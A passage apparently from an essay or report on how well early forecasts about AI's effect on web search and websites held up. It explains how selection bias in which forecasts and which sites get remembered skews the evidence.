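The fourteen forecasts in the table are not a random sample of early predictions, so eight out of twelve isn't a success rate for early forecasters as a whole. Journalists repeat bold numbers and seldom write headlines about forecasts that little will change. Gartner's 25% forecast is much easier to find than the 2023 Twitter poll in which hundreds of people correctly predicted that Bing would gain little. As a result, early forecasters look more alarmist than they were.

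Another bias makes early forecasts look more accurate than they were. People have more reason to revisit a forecast that turned out well, as Seer did with its post about Google's survival, than one that turned out badly. Some stop forecasting altogether. When Search Engine Roundtable reported the Bing poll, its writer had given up predicting changes in market share, saying "I am almost always wrong".

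The choice of websites has the same problem. Stack Overflow and Chegg are well-known examples because they collapsed. Few people would have written about a site that looked just as easy to replace in 2023 but did fine. The evidence that sites lose more when AI can replace them more easily therefore comes from a handful of cases, most of them chosen in hindsight. Agarwal and Sen's finding that informational searches lost the most clicks is better evidence, because they assigned people to groups before they saw the results.
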